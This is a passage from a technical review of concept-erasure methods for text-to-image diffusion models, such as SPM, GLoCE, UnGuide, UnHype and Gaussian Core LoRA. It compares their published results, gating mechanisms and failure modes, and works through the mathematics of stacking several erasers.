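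This rule gives less protection to concepts closer to the target. Lyu and colleagues chose it so that an eraser for "Mickey" would also affect "Mickey Mouse". In their sample images, the eraser did this and left ordinary mice largely unchanged. But Minnie Mouse is also close to Mickey, and the eraser visibly damaged pictures of her. Lyu and colleagues list this as a failure and leave open whether an eraser for Mickey should also remove features such as his round black ears. The character's owner might want the ears removed, but someone asking for Minnie would not. A similarity score alone can't distinguish another name for the target from a related concept, so someone has to decide what the eraser should cover.

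### Facilitated Transport

The second safeguard acts during generation. It is a gate, a rule that decides how strongly an eraser acts on a given prompt, and Lyu and colleagues call it Facilitated Transport. For an eraser of concept c and a prompt p, it sets the strength to the larger of two scores:

γ(p) = max(s_CLIP, s_word)

Here s_CLIP is the similarity in CLIP's text space between the concept's name and the whole prompt, and s_word is the share of the name's tokens (roughly its words) that also occur in the prompt.

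CLIP similarity alone would sometimes set the eraser's strength too low. The prompt "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", because most of it describes the scene. The eraser would run at less than half strength even though the prompt names the painter. But both words of the name appear in the prompt, so s_word is 1 and the eraser runs at full strength.

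The rule can also apply the eraser too strongly or too weakly. "A white van outside a bakery" contains one of the two words in "Van Gogh", so the eraser would run at a strength of at least 0.5. If a prompt describes the swirling night sky without naming the painter, s_word drops to 0 and the strength depends on the CLIP similarity alone, which is probably lower without the name. The formula also has no cut-off, so an unrelated prompt with a similarity of 0.2 still receives a fifth of the eraser's effect.

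The 1.7 MB SPM file is easy to plug in, but it doesn't contain the gate, which is part of the generation code. According to the original instructions, the gate doesn't work when users load an SPM as an ordinary LoRA in SD-WebUI, a program for generating images, and the SPM then damages non-target concepts more. Civitai, a website for sharing image models, keeps a public copy of the code and these instructions.

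### Results for single concepts

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 800 images per concept. The table shows the results for Snoopy and three non-target concepts after Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy. The FID values again compare each model with the unerased one.

| Method | Snoopy: CLIP score | Snoopy: classified as the surrogate | Mickey: FID | Dog: FID | Legislator: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
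| Unerased model | 74.43 | 0.62% | – | – | – |
| ESD | 44.50 | 77.62% | 129.07 | 45.94 | 55.18 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.81 | 5.50% | 110.85 | 96.36 | 55.74 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.59 | 0.25% | 53.64 | 75.72 | 47.42 |
| SPM | 55.48 | 20.12% | 28.39 | 10.11 | 7.40 |

SPM changes the other concepts far less than any competing method. It erases Snoopy more thoroughly than Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia, but much less thoroughly than ESD. Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient, based on sample images.

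The default settings may be more cautious than necessary. Raising η from 1 to 10 doubled the share of Snoopy images classified as the surrogate, to 41.38%, while Mickey's FID rose only from 28.39 to 29.80.

SPM did well on both counts with artists' styles. Erasing Picasso's style lowered its CLIP score from 70.16 to 49.22, compared with 57.45 for ESD and 55.45 for Concept Ablation. Van Gogh's FID was 43.70 with SPM, 94.43 with ESD and 119.26 with Concept Ablation. Lyu and colleagues recommend twice the normal strength for styles, which may be why styles disappear more completely than cartoon characters.

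SPMs can also erase a single famous painting. After an SPM erased Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, the model's version of the painting scored 0.04 for similarity to the original model's version, on a copy-detection metric where higher values mean closer copies. Hokusai's *Red Fuji* still scored 0.77, and Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* scored 0.99.

The 2023 paper compares SPM only with methods from 2022 and 2023. It shows sample images for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL but reports no scores for them.

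### One dimension and two safeguards

A wider adapter brought no improvement. Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey with adapters of 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions, which correspond to LoRA ranks. Mickey's CLIP score came out at 63.04, 61.96, 62.70 and 62.01, and Snoopy's FID stayed between 31.21 and 32.08. All four adapters used both safeguards, so the similar scores might only mean that the safeguards set the limit. A separate test of the components supports that reading, because without the safeguards a one-dimensional adapter lowered Mickey's score much further:

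| Safeguards in use | Mickey: CLIP score | Mickey: classified as the surrogate | Snoopy: FID | Legislator: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased model | 71.94 | 2.50% | – | – |
| None | 45.68 | 78.88% | 103.50 | 60.61 |
| Latent anchoring | 53.67 | 35.12% | 50.33 | 27.29 |
| Gate | 54.06 | 41.12% | 42.25 | 28.34 |
| Both | 63.04 | 13.50% | 31.28 | 10.67 |

The safeguards protect non-target concepts, lowering Snoopy's FID from 103.50 to 31.28. But they also appear to preserve the target, Mickey, whose CLIP score rises from 45.68 to 63.04, undoing about two thirds of the drop that erasure had achieved.

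Lyu and colleagues instead say that Mickey is missing from the pictures in every version, and that the scores differ because of other parts of the image, such as the background. This is plausible for latent anchoring. A model that still draws a cartoon scene without Mickey may get a higher Mickey score than one that draws an empty background, but the lower score wouldn't mean a better erasure. The classification has a similar weakness, because with an empty prompt as the surrogate, CLIP might classify any cartoon animal as "Mickey".

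The explanation doesn't account for the gate's effect. The prompts in this test name Mickey, so s_word is 1, the gate is fully open, and the layers compute exactly what they would without it. The background should be identical too. Yet adding the gate raised Mickey's score from 45.68 to 54.06 without latent anchoring, and from 53.67 to 63.04 with it. The published formula can't produce these increases, so something else must have differed between the runs.

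An independent test in *SPEED* (2025) supports this conclusion. It compares SPM with and without the gate. The target concept's scores are identical either way, with a CLIP score of 23.72 (on a different scale) and an FID of 116.26. The gate lowered the FID for all five non-target concepts, in one case from 43.03 to 31.21. As the formula predicts, the gate reduces damage to other concepts without weakening erasure when the prompt names the target. Mickey's score in the original test remains unexplained, and counting the images in which he still appears would be a better check than either CLIP measure.

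### Nudity and the later re-tests

Lyu and colleagues trained an SPM on the single word "nudity" and tested it on the I2P prompts. NudeNet detected 85.3% fewer exposed body parts than with the original model. Lyu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on filtered data, reduced the count by less than 30%, whereas Gandikota and colleagues measured a reduction of nearly half.

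This result required 15,000 training steps instead of 3,000, η = 3, a weaker anchoring loss, and an eraser strength of 2. Many I2P prompts don't mention nudity, so a gate that compares the prompt with the word "nudity" would weaken the eraser on the prompts where nudity is unexpected. Lyu and colleagues say the result falls short of what a safe image service needs.

A much later comparison is less favourable. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces its own erasure method, CeFlune, and compares it with 15 others on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each of six concepts, the researchers used 200 prompts for which the original model had drawn the concept five times out of five. Detectors trained for each type of content then checked the images generated after erasure. The erasure rate is the percentage of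 images in which the detector did not find the concept. The last row gives the CLIP score for 200 everyday captions, a rough measure of whether the model still follows other prompts.

| Concept | Unerased model | SPM | ESD | CPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25.0 | 47.0 | 68.5 | 82.0 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0 | 53.5 | 90.0 | 13.0 |
| Church | 1.5 | 23.0 | 73.0 | 99.5 |
| Garbage truck | 3.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
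| Parachute | 23.5 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Tench (a fish) | 32.0 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Mean erasure rate | 14.17 | 60.08 | 86.00 | 82.42 |
| Mean CLIP score, other prompts | 25.75 | 25.79 | 24.99 | 25.82 |

SPM's mean erasure rate of 60.08% is the second-lowest of the 15 methods, and its CLIP score of 25.79 is the second-highest. This fits the original Snoopy results, where SPM preserved a lot and erased moderately. Because the test uses content detectors, background changes are a less convincing explanation here than they were for Mickey's CLIP score. The classifier labeled a church as the main object in 77% of the images, and those images probably do contain a church.

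The nudity figures differ most from the original claim. In Li and colleagues' test, the share of images with detected nudity fell from 75% to 53%, a reduction of about 29%, compared with the 85.3% that Lyu and colleagues reported. The two reductions aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues chose prompts that reliably produce nudity and count an image as nude if the detector finds even an exposed belly, armpit or foot. The SPM might also need the higher strength that its developers used. Still, the gap is too large to treat 85.3% as SPM's general success rate.

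SPM's low erasure rate can be improved without doing more damage to the rest of the model. CPE, a later small adapter that, unlike SPM, learns its gate during training, matched SPM's CLIP score and had an average erasure rate of 82.42%. But it almost completely failed to erase Van Gogh, for which SPM's rate was 53.5%.

SPM did even worse on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a transformer instead of a U-Net. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports that Snoopy's CLIP score fell only from 28.48 to 28.43 after erasure. The images of Snoopy did change, with an FID of 31.41, but images of Mickey changed about as much, with an FID of 31.18.

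SPM has attracted a large user, Civitai, which announced in April 2024 that it was testing SPMs on its platform to remove the concept of children from image models, so that nobody could use them to make sexual images of children. The company reported promising results but gave no figures. According to the notes in its copy of the code, Civitai trains SPMs for several concepts and merges them into one for its own image generator. A merged file can't have a separate strength for each concept and prompt, so Civitai's set-up doesn't use Facilitated Transport as Lyu and colleagues designed it. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) objects that malicious users can simply remove an SPM, but visitors to a hosted generator can't do this because they never get access to the file.

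## Erasers that switch on only for the prompts or image regions that need them

Lyu and colleagues gave SPM a gate, Facilitated Transport, that compares the prompt with the concept's name. Four later methods, GLoCE, UnGuide, UnHype and Gaussian Core LoRA, focus mainly on this kind of control. Their effect depends on the prompt or on the part of the image, and UnHype and Gaussian Core LoRA also change the update itself from prompt to prompt.

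### Why a fixed update can be too blunt

An ordinary LoRA adds the same update, BA, to a layer for every prompt. Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *UnHype* that such an update affects every image, so it easily damages concepts close to the target.

A broad concept like "violence" covers different clusters of prompts, such as fist fights and battlefields. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Core LoRA*, call these clusters modes and argue that each needs its own correction. Suppose half the prompts need the correction (1, 0) and the other half need (0, 1). The single update with the smallest average squared error is the mean, (0.5, 0.5), which gives every prompt half of the correction it needs and half of one it doesn't. Doubling the update to (1, 1) gives every prompt the full correction it needs, but also the full correction meant for the other half.

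Gong and colleagues checked whether real prompts behave like this. For each prompt, they computed the direction in which training would change the LoRA's weights, then compared these directions. For violence, the cosine similarity averaged 0.21 within a mode and 0.06 between modes. For sexual content, it averaged 0.24 and 0.12. The directions are more alike within a mode than between modes, but they still differ rather a lot within each one, so a handful of modes captures only part of the variety.

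A prompt can also name both a concept to erase and one to keep. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) gives the example "A portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried", where only Musk is to be erased. A gate that covers the whole prompt has to switch the eraser on, so the eraser also acts on Seyfried's face. The paper's method, GLoCE, therefore applies a gate separately to each part of the image.

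### GLoCE: a switch for each image patch

Inside the U-Net, each layer represents the picture as a grid of vectors, one per patch. GLoCE adds a small module to the layers' outputs, which turns a patch's vector x into

f(x) = (1 − g(x)) · x + g(x) · (Px + b)

The gate g(x) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the module leaves the patch unchanged, and at 1 it replaces the patch with Px + b.

P and b come from a formula, without training. The program generates a few images of the target and a few of a surrogate, such as "a person", and collects the patch vectors. It then finds the principal components of each set, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Lee and colleagues found that a small number of directions accounts for most of the variation, even in a layer whose vectors have 640 entries. Let the columns of T be the main directions of the target and those of S the main directions of the surrogate,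 with m_tar and m_sur for the average vectors and κ for a scaling factor. Then

P = κ · SSᵀ(I − TTᵀ) and b = κ · m_sur − P · m_tar

In P, the bracket acts first and removes the target's main directions from x. SSᵀ then keeps only the part that lies along the surrogate's main directions. When x is the average target patch, m_tar, the two terms with P cancel, leaving κ · m_sur, the surrogate's average patch scaled by κ.

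The gate uses a sigmoid σ, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

g(x) = σ(k · (‖Vᵀ(x − m_cat)‖² − τ))

Here m_cat is the average vector for the category, such as "a celebrity". Subtracting it leaves what distinguishes George Clooney from celebrities in general, and V contains the main directions of that difference. The squared length is the patch's score, and the gate opens when it exceeds the threshold τ.

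To set τ, the program generates images of similar people who should not be erased and records the highest patch score for each. The threshold is the average of these scores plus a chosen multiple of their variance. Lee and colleagues then choose k so that the gate reaches 0.99 when a score exceeds τ by one thousandth of that multiple. With a multiple of 2, this distance is 0.002 and k is about 2,300. The gate therefore works almost like an on-off switch. If τ were 5, a patch scoring 4.99 would stay unchanged and one scoring 5.01 would get the full replacement.

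Setting up GLoCE requires only a few generated images. During generation, every adapted layer multiplies its patch vectors by several thin matrices at each step.

In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues erased a celebrity and generated pictures from prompts that named both that person and someone else. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3 and compared GLoCE with six methods, including ESD, MACE and UCE, which rewrites the cross-attention weights with a formula. In their sample images, the other methods often spoil the second person too, whereas GLoCE changes mainly the target's region. They also report better erasure, preservation and robustness when prompts name only one concept.

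### UnGuide: steering with two models

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *UnGuide*, start from an ordinary rank-1 LoRA and train it with the same erasing loss as SPM. To erase "cat", for example, they use "forest" as the surrogate. The new part comes at generation time, when the sampler combines two guided predictions, one from the original model and one from the model with the LoRA:

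ε = w · ε_original + (1 − w) · ε_LoRA

At w = 1, the formula gives the original model's prediction. At w = −1, it gives 2ε_LoRA − ε_original, which moves past the LoRA's prediction, further from the original. If the original prediction contained a cat component of 1 and the LoRA reduced it to 0.2, w = −1 would take it to −0.6. At w = 2, the formula moves past the original prediction, away from the LoRA's, and corrects for side effects of the LoRA. Polowczyk and colleagues use w = −1 for prompts that should lose the concept. For all other prompts, they use w = 2 in the object tests and w = 1 in the nudity test.

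To choose between the two values, the program measures how much the LoRA changes the prediction for a prompt c:

1. The original model partly denoises a random grid for c, which gives z_t.
2. Both models predict the noise in z_t, and the program computes the length of the difference, ‖ε_LoRA(z_t, c, t) − ε_original(z_t, c, t)‖.
3. It repeats this from other random grids and averages the lengths.
4. It does the same for the empty prompt. If the average for c is larger, w is −1.

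With the cat eraser, one such measurement gave 5.79 for "a photo of the cat", 5.27 for the empty prompt and 3.12 for "a photo of the ship". The cat prompt is only narrowly above the empty prompt, so the number of repeats matters. Polowczyk and colleagues list 12 measurements without repeats. In four of them the cat prompt was below the empty prompt, so the gate would have missed it, and in three the ship prompt was above the empty prompt. Neither error occurs in the 24 measurements with 10 or 30 repeats.

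These repeats took 9.8 seconds in the nudity setting (10 repeats of 10 denoising steps) and 69 seconds in the object setting (30 repeats of 25 steps). That is a long wait for someone who wants a single image, since Wójcik and colleagues generated a complete picture with the same model in 2.5 seconds on an A100. Polowczyk and colleagues call the extra time minimal because commercial services already produce several images at once and the half-finished images from the repeats can be completed. After the measurement, the sampler also has to run both models at every step unless w is 1.

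In the main experiment, Polowczyk and colleagues separately erased each of the ten object classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For each prompt, they generated 200 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to assign each image to one of the ten classes. The table gives the average percentage of images that CLIP recognised as the class in question, which for synonyms is the erased class.

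| Method | Erased class | Its synonyms | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.63 | 83.64 | 98.63 |
| ESD-u | 18.27 | 16.26 | 86.76 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 98.45 |
| UnGuide | 6.54 | 7.67 | 98.65 |

UnGuide erases more than ESD-u and UCE and leaves the other classes intact. But differences below about 10% mean little, because CLIP must pick one of ten labels even for a picture that shows none of them. The table omits MACE because its published figures contain an error. Its results for dog, frog, horse and truck exactly repeat those for automobile, bird, cat and ship, and its average is identical to the ship result. UnGuide's claimed two-point lead over MACE on the combined score therefore needs to be recalculated.

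For nudity, Polowczyk and colleagues trained the LoRA on layers other than cross-attention, so that it would depend less on the wording of the prompt. NudeNet detected 31 exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts, compared with 743 for the original model and 111 for MACE.

### UnHype: a new LoRA for each prompt

Like HyperErase, UnHype produces a LoRA for each prompt. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. The hypernetwork takes the prompt's CLIP embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and outputs all the A and B matrices that the image model needs. For a harmless prompt these matrices should be close to zero, so UnHype has no separate gate.

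The obvious way to train the hypernetwork would be to show it many concepts, each with a finished LoRA, but someone would have to train all those LoRAs first. Wójcik and colleagues instead train the hypernetwork H to imitate the path that LoRA training would take. H gets a second input, s, which counts the imagined training steps from 0 to S. If L_task is the erasing loss from UnGuide and μ the learning rate, one real training step would change the LoRA's weights by −μ∇L_task. The removal loss compares this with what H does between s and s + 1:

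L_remove = ‖H(c, s+1) − H(c, s) + μ∇L_task‖²

It is zero when the two changes match. A retention loss keeps the output for non-target concepts where it started, at zero weights:

L_retain = ‖H(c_keep, s) − H(c_keep, 0)‖²

At generation time, the program runs H once with s = S and loads the resulting LoRA. In Stable Diffusion, the LoRA affects only the prediction made with the prompt. The original model makes the prediction without the prompt, so guidance still starts from an unaltered baseline. Flux, a newer transformer-based generator, doesn't usually make two separate predictions, so the LoRA applies throughout.

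Training UnHype took 148 minutes on one RTX 4090, compared with 41 for ESD, but a single run can cover many concepts. Generating an image then took 2.690 seconds, compared with 2.659 with an ordinary LoRA and 2.543 with no LoRA. UnHype therefore takes far less compute to run than UnGuide.

In the largest test, Wójcik and colleagues used one hypernetwork to erase 100 celebrities and tried to preserve 100 others. They generated 25 images of each erased person and counted how often the GIPHY detector recognised a face.

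| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Preserved celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 20.41% | 33.28% |
| MACE | 3.52% | 81.81% |
| TRCE | 5.11% | 85.32% |
| UnHype | 0.46% | 86.35% |

UnHype does best on both measures. All the erased names were also in its training list and the test prompts name the person directly, so the result shows that one hypernetwork can distinguish 100 names. This test doesn't measure how well UnHype handles prompts that describe a celebrity without the name.

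After UnHype erased nudity, NudeNet detected it 8 times in images generated from the I2P prompts, using the same threshold as in UnGuide's test. UnHype's CLIP score for everyday captions was 31.43, about the same as the original model's 31.34. On Flux, nudity detections fell from 605 to 32.

### Gaussian Core LoRA: an update that follows the part of the concept

Gong and colleagues keep one pair of matrices for a broad concept and put a small matrix, the core, between them:

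ΔW(z) = g(z) · B · C(z) · A

Here z describes the prompt, g(z) is a gate, and C(z) changes how the parts of the LoRA work together.

Before training, a program fills in templates to create 1,000 prompts for the target concept. For each prompt, it averages the text encoder's vectors and compresses the average into a shorter vector, z. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the z vectors, describing them as overlapping elliptical clouds. By a standard criterion that weighs fit against complexity, the best number of clouds was three for hate and five for violence.

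The gate depends on how far a new prompt lies from the nearest cloud. If d_k is the squared distance to the centre of cloud k, scaled by the cloud's spread in each direction, and τ_k is the distance that covers 95% of its prompts (90% for the more compact concepts), then

r(z) = min_k d_k(z)/τ_k and g(z) = σ((1 − r(z))/0.2)

The eraser applies 92% of its strength to a prompt well inside a cloud (r = 0.5), 50% to one at the edge (r = 1), and 8% to one outside it (r = 1.5).

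For the core, the program computes the probability that the prompt belongs to each cloud. A small network turns these probabilities, together with a learned code for the layer, into a matrix R of limited size, and the core is

C(z) = I + 0.5 · R(z)

In an ordinary LoRA, each row of A activates only the matching column of B. The core lets a row activate other columns too, in proportions that depend on the prompt. A prompt that lies between two clouds gets a blend. The limit on R also reduces the risk of the inflated updates that Sun and colleagues saw in HyperErase.

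Training adjusts A, B, the small network and the layer codes, while the clouds stay fixed. A language model first rewrites every unsafe prompt p⁻ as a harmless one, p⁺, that keeps the rest of the scene. The rewritten prompt then serves as the surrogate:

L = ‖ε_adapted(p⁻) − ε_frozen(p⁺)‖² + 0.5 · ‖ε_adapted(p⁺) − ε_frozen(p⁺)‖²

The second term discourages changes to harmless scenes. The adapter trains for 20 passes through the 1,000 pairs. At generation time, z depends only on the prompt, so the program can compute the gate and the cores once, before denoising begins.

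In the main experiment, Gong and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained one adapter for each of the seven I2P categories. They generated 400 images per category and counted those that the Q16 classifier marked as unsafe. The averages below are calculated from their results for each category. Prototype-Guided is another recent method for broad concepts.

| Method | Violence | Sexual content | Average of all seven | FID, everyday captions | CLIP score, everyday captions |
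|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5% | 55.0% | 33.1% | – | 28.6 |
| ESD-x | 6.8% | 16.0% | 10.9% | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| MACE | 8.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 38.5 | 23.8 |
| Prototype-Guided | 6.3% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Gaussian Core LoRA | 5.5% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.6 | 27.4 |

The 7.95% reduction that Gong and colleagues report over the best rival is a relative figure. The absolute difference is 0.4 percentage points, or about 11 of 2,800 images, which is too small to establish a lead in erasure. The advantage on everyday captions is clearer.

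Comparing the method with a plain LoRA is a more direct test of the argument against fixed updates. The plain LoRA left 15.3% of the violence images and 4.8% of the sexual images unsafe, compared with 5.5% and 0.0% for the full method. The full method's violence figure rose to 9.5% when every prompt had to belong to exactly one cloud. The gain over the plain LoRA is largest for violence, the concept with the most varied prompts, as expected if the argument is right.

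### Missed paraphrases and false alarms

A gate can fail by staying closed when a prompt describes the target in other words, or by opening for a harmless prompt. All four methods show at least one of these errors.

UnGuide's gate responds to the LoRA's effect rather than to particular words, so it should handle synonyms well. It did for most classes, but CLIP still recognised a bird in 18.3% of the images generated from synonyms for "bird", and in 16.0% of those generated from "bird" itself.

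The nudity test suggests that the gate also opened for many harmless prompts. Polowczyk and colleagues set w = 1, which reproduces the original model's images, whenever an everyday caption scored below the empty prompt. If the gate had stayed closed for every everyday caption, the scores for those captions would have matched the original model's. Instead, the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 29.61 and FID rose from 14.04 to 14.85, though different test set-ups for the two models could also explain the change.

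Wójcik and colleagues' bird result is better evidence than their airplane result for their claim that UnHype generalises to synonyms it has never seen. The airplane synonyms "jet", "plane" and "aircraft" appear in both the training and test prompts. For birds, training used "owl", "warbler" and "songbird", while the usual test words, listed by Polowczyk and colleagues, are "avian", "fowl" and "winged creature". CLIP recognised a bird in 11.9% of the images for the synonyms after erasure, compared with 95.5% for the original model.

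*UnHype* also includes a test with groups of similar classes, some of which the model should lose and others keep. A classifier recognised the erased classes in 9.0% of images on average and the preserved ones in 83.3%, the best balance among the methods compared. The averages hide large errors in both directions:

| Class | Intended result | Original model | With UnHype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | erase | 86.7% | 25.5% |
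| Tiger cat | erase | 80.0% | 30.5% |
| Egyptian cat | keep | 95.0% | 46.5% |
| Persian cat | keep | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | keep | 93.3% | 16.0% |
| Pug | keep | 90.0% | 100.0% |

The choice of surrogate partly determines how far the damage spreads. When Wójcik and colleagues used "cat" as the surrogate for the erased cat breeds, the effect spread to all the other breeds, so they switched to "animal". In a separate test on ten object classes, using an empty prompt as the surrogate harmed related concepts more than using a suitable general term. For instance, erasing "golf ball" made golf clubs lose their metal heads.

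Single words can also trigger UnHype. Its nudity eraser altered pictures for "a nude color lipstick on a marble countertop" and "a naked mole rat in a burrow". It also altered a medical illustration whose prompt contained neither "nude" nor "naked". Wójcik and colleagues show only five such prompts with two images each, too few to estimate how common the problem is.

GLoCE's threshold depends on which similar people the program generated images of beforehand, so it may protect other people less well. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that GLoCE suppresses the target but also worsens images of related concepts. That paper proposes a competing method, so an independent test would be useful.

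Gong and colleagues measured the trade-off directly by changing how many of the target prompts the clouds had to cover. Their results for violence were:

| Share of each cloud's prompts inside its boundary | Unsafe images | FID, everyday captions | CLIP score, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.8% | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| 95% | 5.5% | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| 97.5% | 5.3% | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| 100% | 5.5% | 24.1 | 25.3 |

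Widening the boundary beyond 95% barely improved erasure and did more damage to everyday images. A slightly wider boundary evidently would not catch the prompts that still produced violence.

Hostile prompts, written or optimised to bring the target back, are a harder test. On two sets of 95 such prompts for nudity, NudeNet detected nudity in 0% and 1.05% of UnHype's images, compared with about 90% for the original model. Wójcik and colleagues don't state whether the search for these prompts took the hypernetwork into account, and an attacker who knew about it might do better. For Gaussian Core LoRA, Gong and colleagues optimised three sets of prompts separately against each erased model. Between 2.0% and 14.5% of its images were unsafe, compared with 11.0% to 17.0% for MACE. These results can't be used to rank Gaussian Core LoRA against UnHype, because the prompts and classifiers differ.

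UnGuide and UnHype follow the same procedure and report the same figures for the older methods, so their results can be compared on the objects they share. On a combined score for erasing the class, erasing its synonyms and preserving the rest, UnGuide is ahead for airplanes (97.85 against 94.59) and ships (96.73 against 94.44), and UnHype is ahead for birds (92.52 against 88.33). For nudity, UnHype has fewer detections and a higher CLIP score. UnHype is also much faster, so it seems the better choice in most cases.

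### Which of them load as ordinary files

| Method | What the decision depends on | Decision made for | Works in an ordinary LoRA loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLoCE | features of the image patch | each patch, layer and step | no |
| UnGuide | size of the LoRA's effect | each prompt | the LoRA does, without the gate |
| UnHype | CLIP embedding of the prompt | each prompt | no |
| Gaussian Core LoRA | averaged text features | each prompt | no |

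Only UnGuide comes with a standard LoRA file. Like an SPM, the file loads in an ordinary program and erases the concept, but without the gate it also acts on unrelated prompts.

A user could run UnHype's hypernetwork once for the word "nudity" and save the resulting LoRA. Most loaders would accept that file, but it would apply the same update to every prompt. The A and B matrices of Gaussian Core LoRA also have the right shape for a LoRA file, but loading them alone is equivalent to setting the gate to 1 and the core to the identity matrix, a combination the adapter was not trained to use.

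GLoCE can't be saved as a LoRA file, even with its gate permanently open. A LoRA file stores the difference between the old and new layers as a pair of thin matrices. Although P has a low rank, replacing x with Px changes almost every direction of x, which is more than thin matrices can represent. Fusing the erasers into the model's weights would disable all four gates, as merging SPMs disables Facilitated Transport. Using them as designed therefore requires control of the generation code.

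## What goes wrong when several erasers act at once

The simplest way to erase several concepts is to stack one eraser for each. But each eraser learned its correction on the unaltered model, so it doesn't account for the changes the others make. If two target concepts overlap, both erasers act on the shared part.

### Two overlapping erasers

Extending the two-dimensional SPM example to two erasers shows the effect. The target concepts are now unit vectors u₁ and u₂ with a cosine similarity of 0.6. As before, the original layer passes its input x on unchanged. Eraser i subtracts the input's component along uᵢ, which is (uᵢ · x) uᵢ.

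For the input u₁, the first eraser measures 1 and the second measures 0.6. The first eraser alone would leave u₁ − u₁ = 0. With both loaded, the layer computes

u₁ − 1 · u₁ − 0.6 · u₂ = −0.6u₂

The second eraser subtracts a part that the first already removed, so the output overshoots. Along u₁, it is −0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36 instead of 0.

Averaging the two updates halves each correction and gives

u₁ − ½ · (u₁ + 0.6u₂) = 0.5u₁ − 0.3u₂

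Along u₁ that is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, so about a third of the target remains.

A joint projection avoids both errors by computing the correction from both directions together. If U is the matrix with u₁ and u₂ as its columns, the layer computes x − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀx. The matrix UᵀU contains the overlap of 0.6, and its inverse corrects the two measurements from (1, 0.6) to (1, 0), because u₁ alone accounts for the whole input. The layer therefore subtracts u₁ once and nothing else, and it does the same for u₂ when the input is u₂. The drawback is that every combination of erasers needs a new projection. MACE and SuPLoRA, which fuse many erasers into one set of weights, and DyME, which combines separate erasers for each request, also do more than add the erasers together.

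The last column of the table gives the length of the change that the erasers make to a neighbouring concept that nobody wants to erase. This concept's vector also has length 1, and its cosine with each target is 0.5.

| How the erasers combine | Output for u₁ | Amount of u₁ left | Change to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eraser alone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both added | −0.6u₂ | −0.36 | 0.89 |
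| Both averaged | 0.5u₁ − 0.3u₂ | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Joint projection | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

The errors grow with the number of erasers. With six targets that all have a cosine of 0.6 with one another, the plain sum leaves the first target at −1.8 times its original strength, and the average leaves it at 0.53 times. If every cosine is 0 instead, the plain sum removes each target exactly, while the average leaves five sixths of it.

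This illustration simplifies what happens in a real network. A real eraser changes many layers, the direction it responds to may differ from the direction it subtracts, and the network applies nonlinear steps such as the softmax between those layers.

### Which measure detects which failure

Stacked erasers can fail in three ways, and no single score covers them all.

| Failure | A measure that detects it | A measure that can miss it |
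|---|---|---|
| A target returns | share of images in which a classifier still finds the target | FID of the target's images, which shows only that they changed |
| Neighbouring concepts degrade | FID against the unerased model, plus a classifier to check whether they are still recognisable | FID for everyday captions |
| General quality falls | FID and CLIP score for everyday captions | a classifier that only names the main object |

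Harmless changes to neighbouring concepts also raise FID, so it should be used with a classifier. A classifier alone isn't enough either, because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, CLIP can fail to detect changes to a non-target concept until much of it has eroded.

The tests also have to load all the erasers together and check each target, since an eraser that works alone may fail when combined with others. Most published tests of plain stacking or averaging combine only two or three erasers, and the largest one that reports scores combines six.

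### SPMs for cartoon characters and paintings

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that images "inevitably become entangled" when several SPMs are installed, which is why they added the gate, Facilitated Transport. In the two-eraser example, a gate that ran the second eraser at half strength for a prompt about the first target would reduce the overshoot from −0.6u₂ to −0.3u₂.

The set of erased characters grew from Snoopy, to Snoopy and Mickey, to Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob. ESD has no separate erasers to stack, so each of its results comes from a model fine-tuned to erase that set of characters. The FID values for Pikachu, dog and legislator compare each model's images with those of the unerased model.

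| Measure | SPM, 1 erased | SPM, 2 | SPM, 3 | ESD, 1 erased | ESD, 2 | ESD, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy: classified as the surrogate | 20.12% | 20.62% | 25.75% | 77.62% | 67.00% | 60.38% |
| Pikachu: FID | 18.61 | 26.69 | 33.19 | 72.18 | 114.25 | 137.23 |
| Pikachu: classified as the surrogate | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.25% | 12.62% | 28.25% | 43.62% |
| Dog: FID | 10.11 | 13.45 | 14.69 | 45.94 | 51.05 | 50.77 |
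| Legislator: FID | 7.40 | 16.03 | 20.66 | 55.18 | 64.74 | 73.96 |
| Everyday captions: FID | 13.24 | 13.26 | 13.26 | 13.68 | 13.69 | 13.46 |

SPM does far less damage than ESD at every stage, and CLIP still classifies nearly all of its Pikachu images as Pikachu. Under ESD, the share of Pikachu images that CLIP assigns to the surrogate more than triples, although FID for everyday captions improves slightly.

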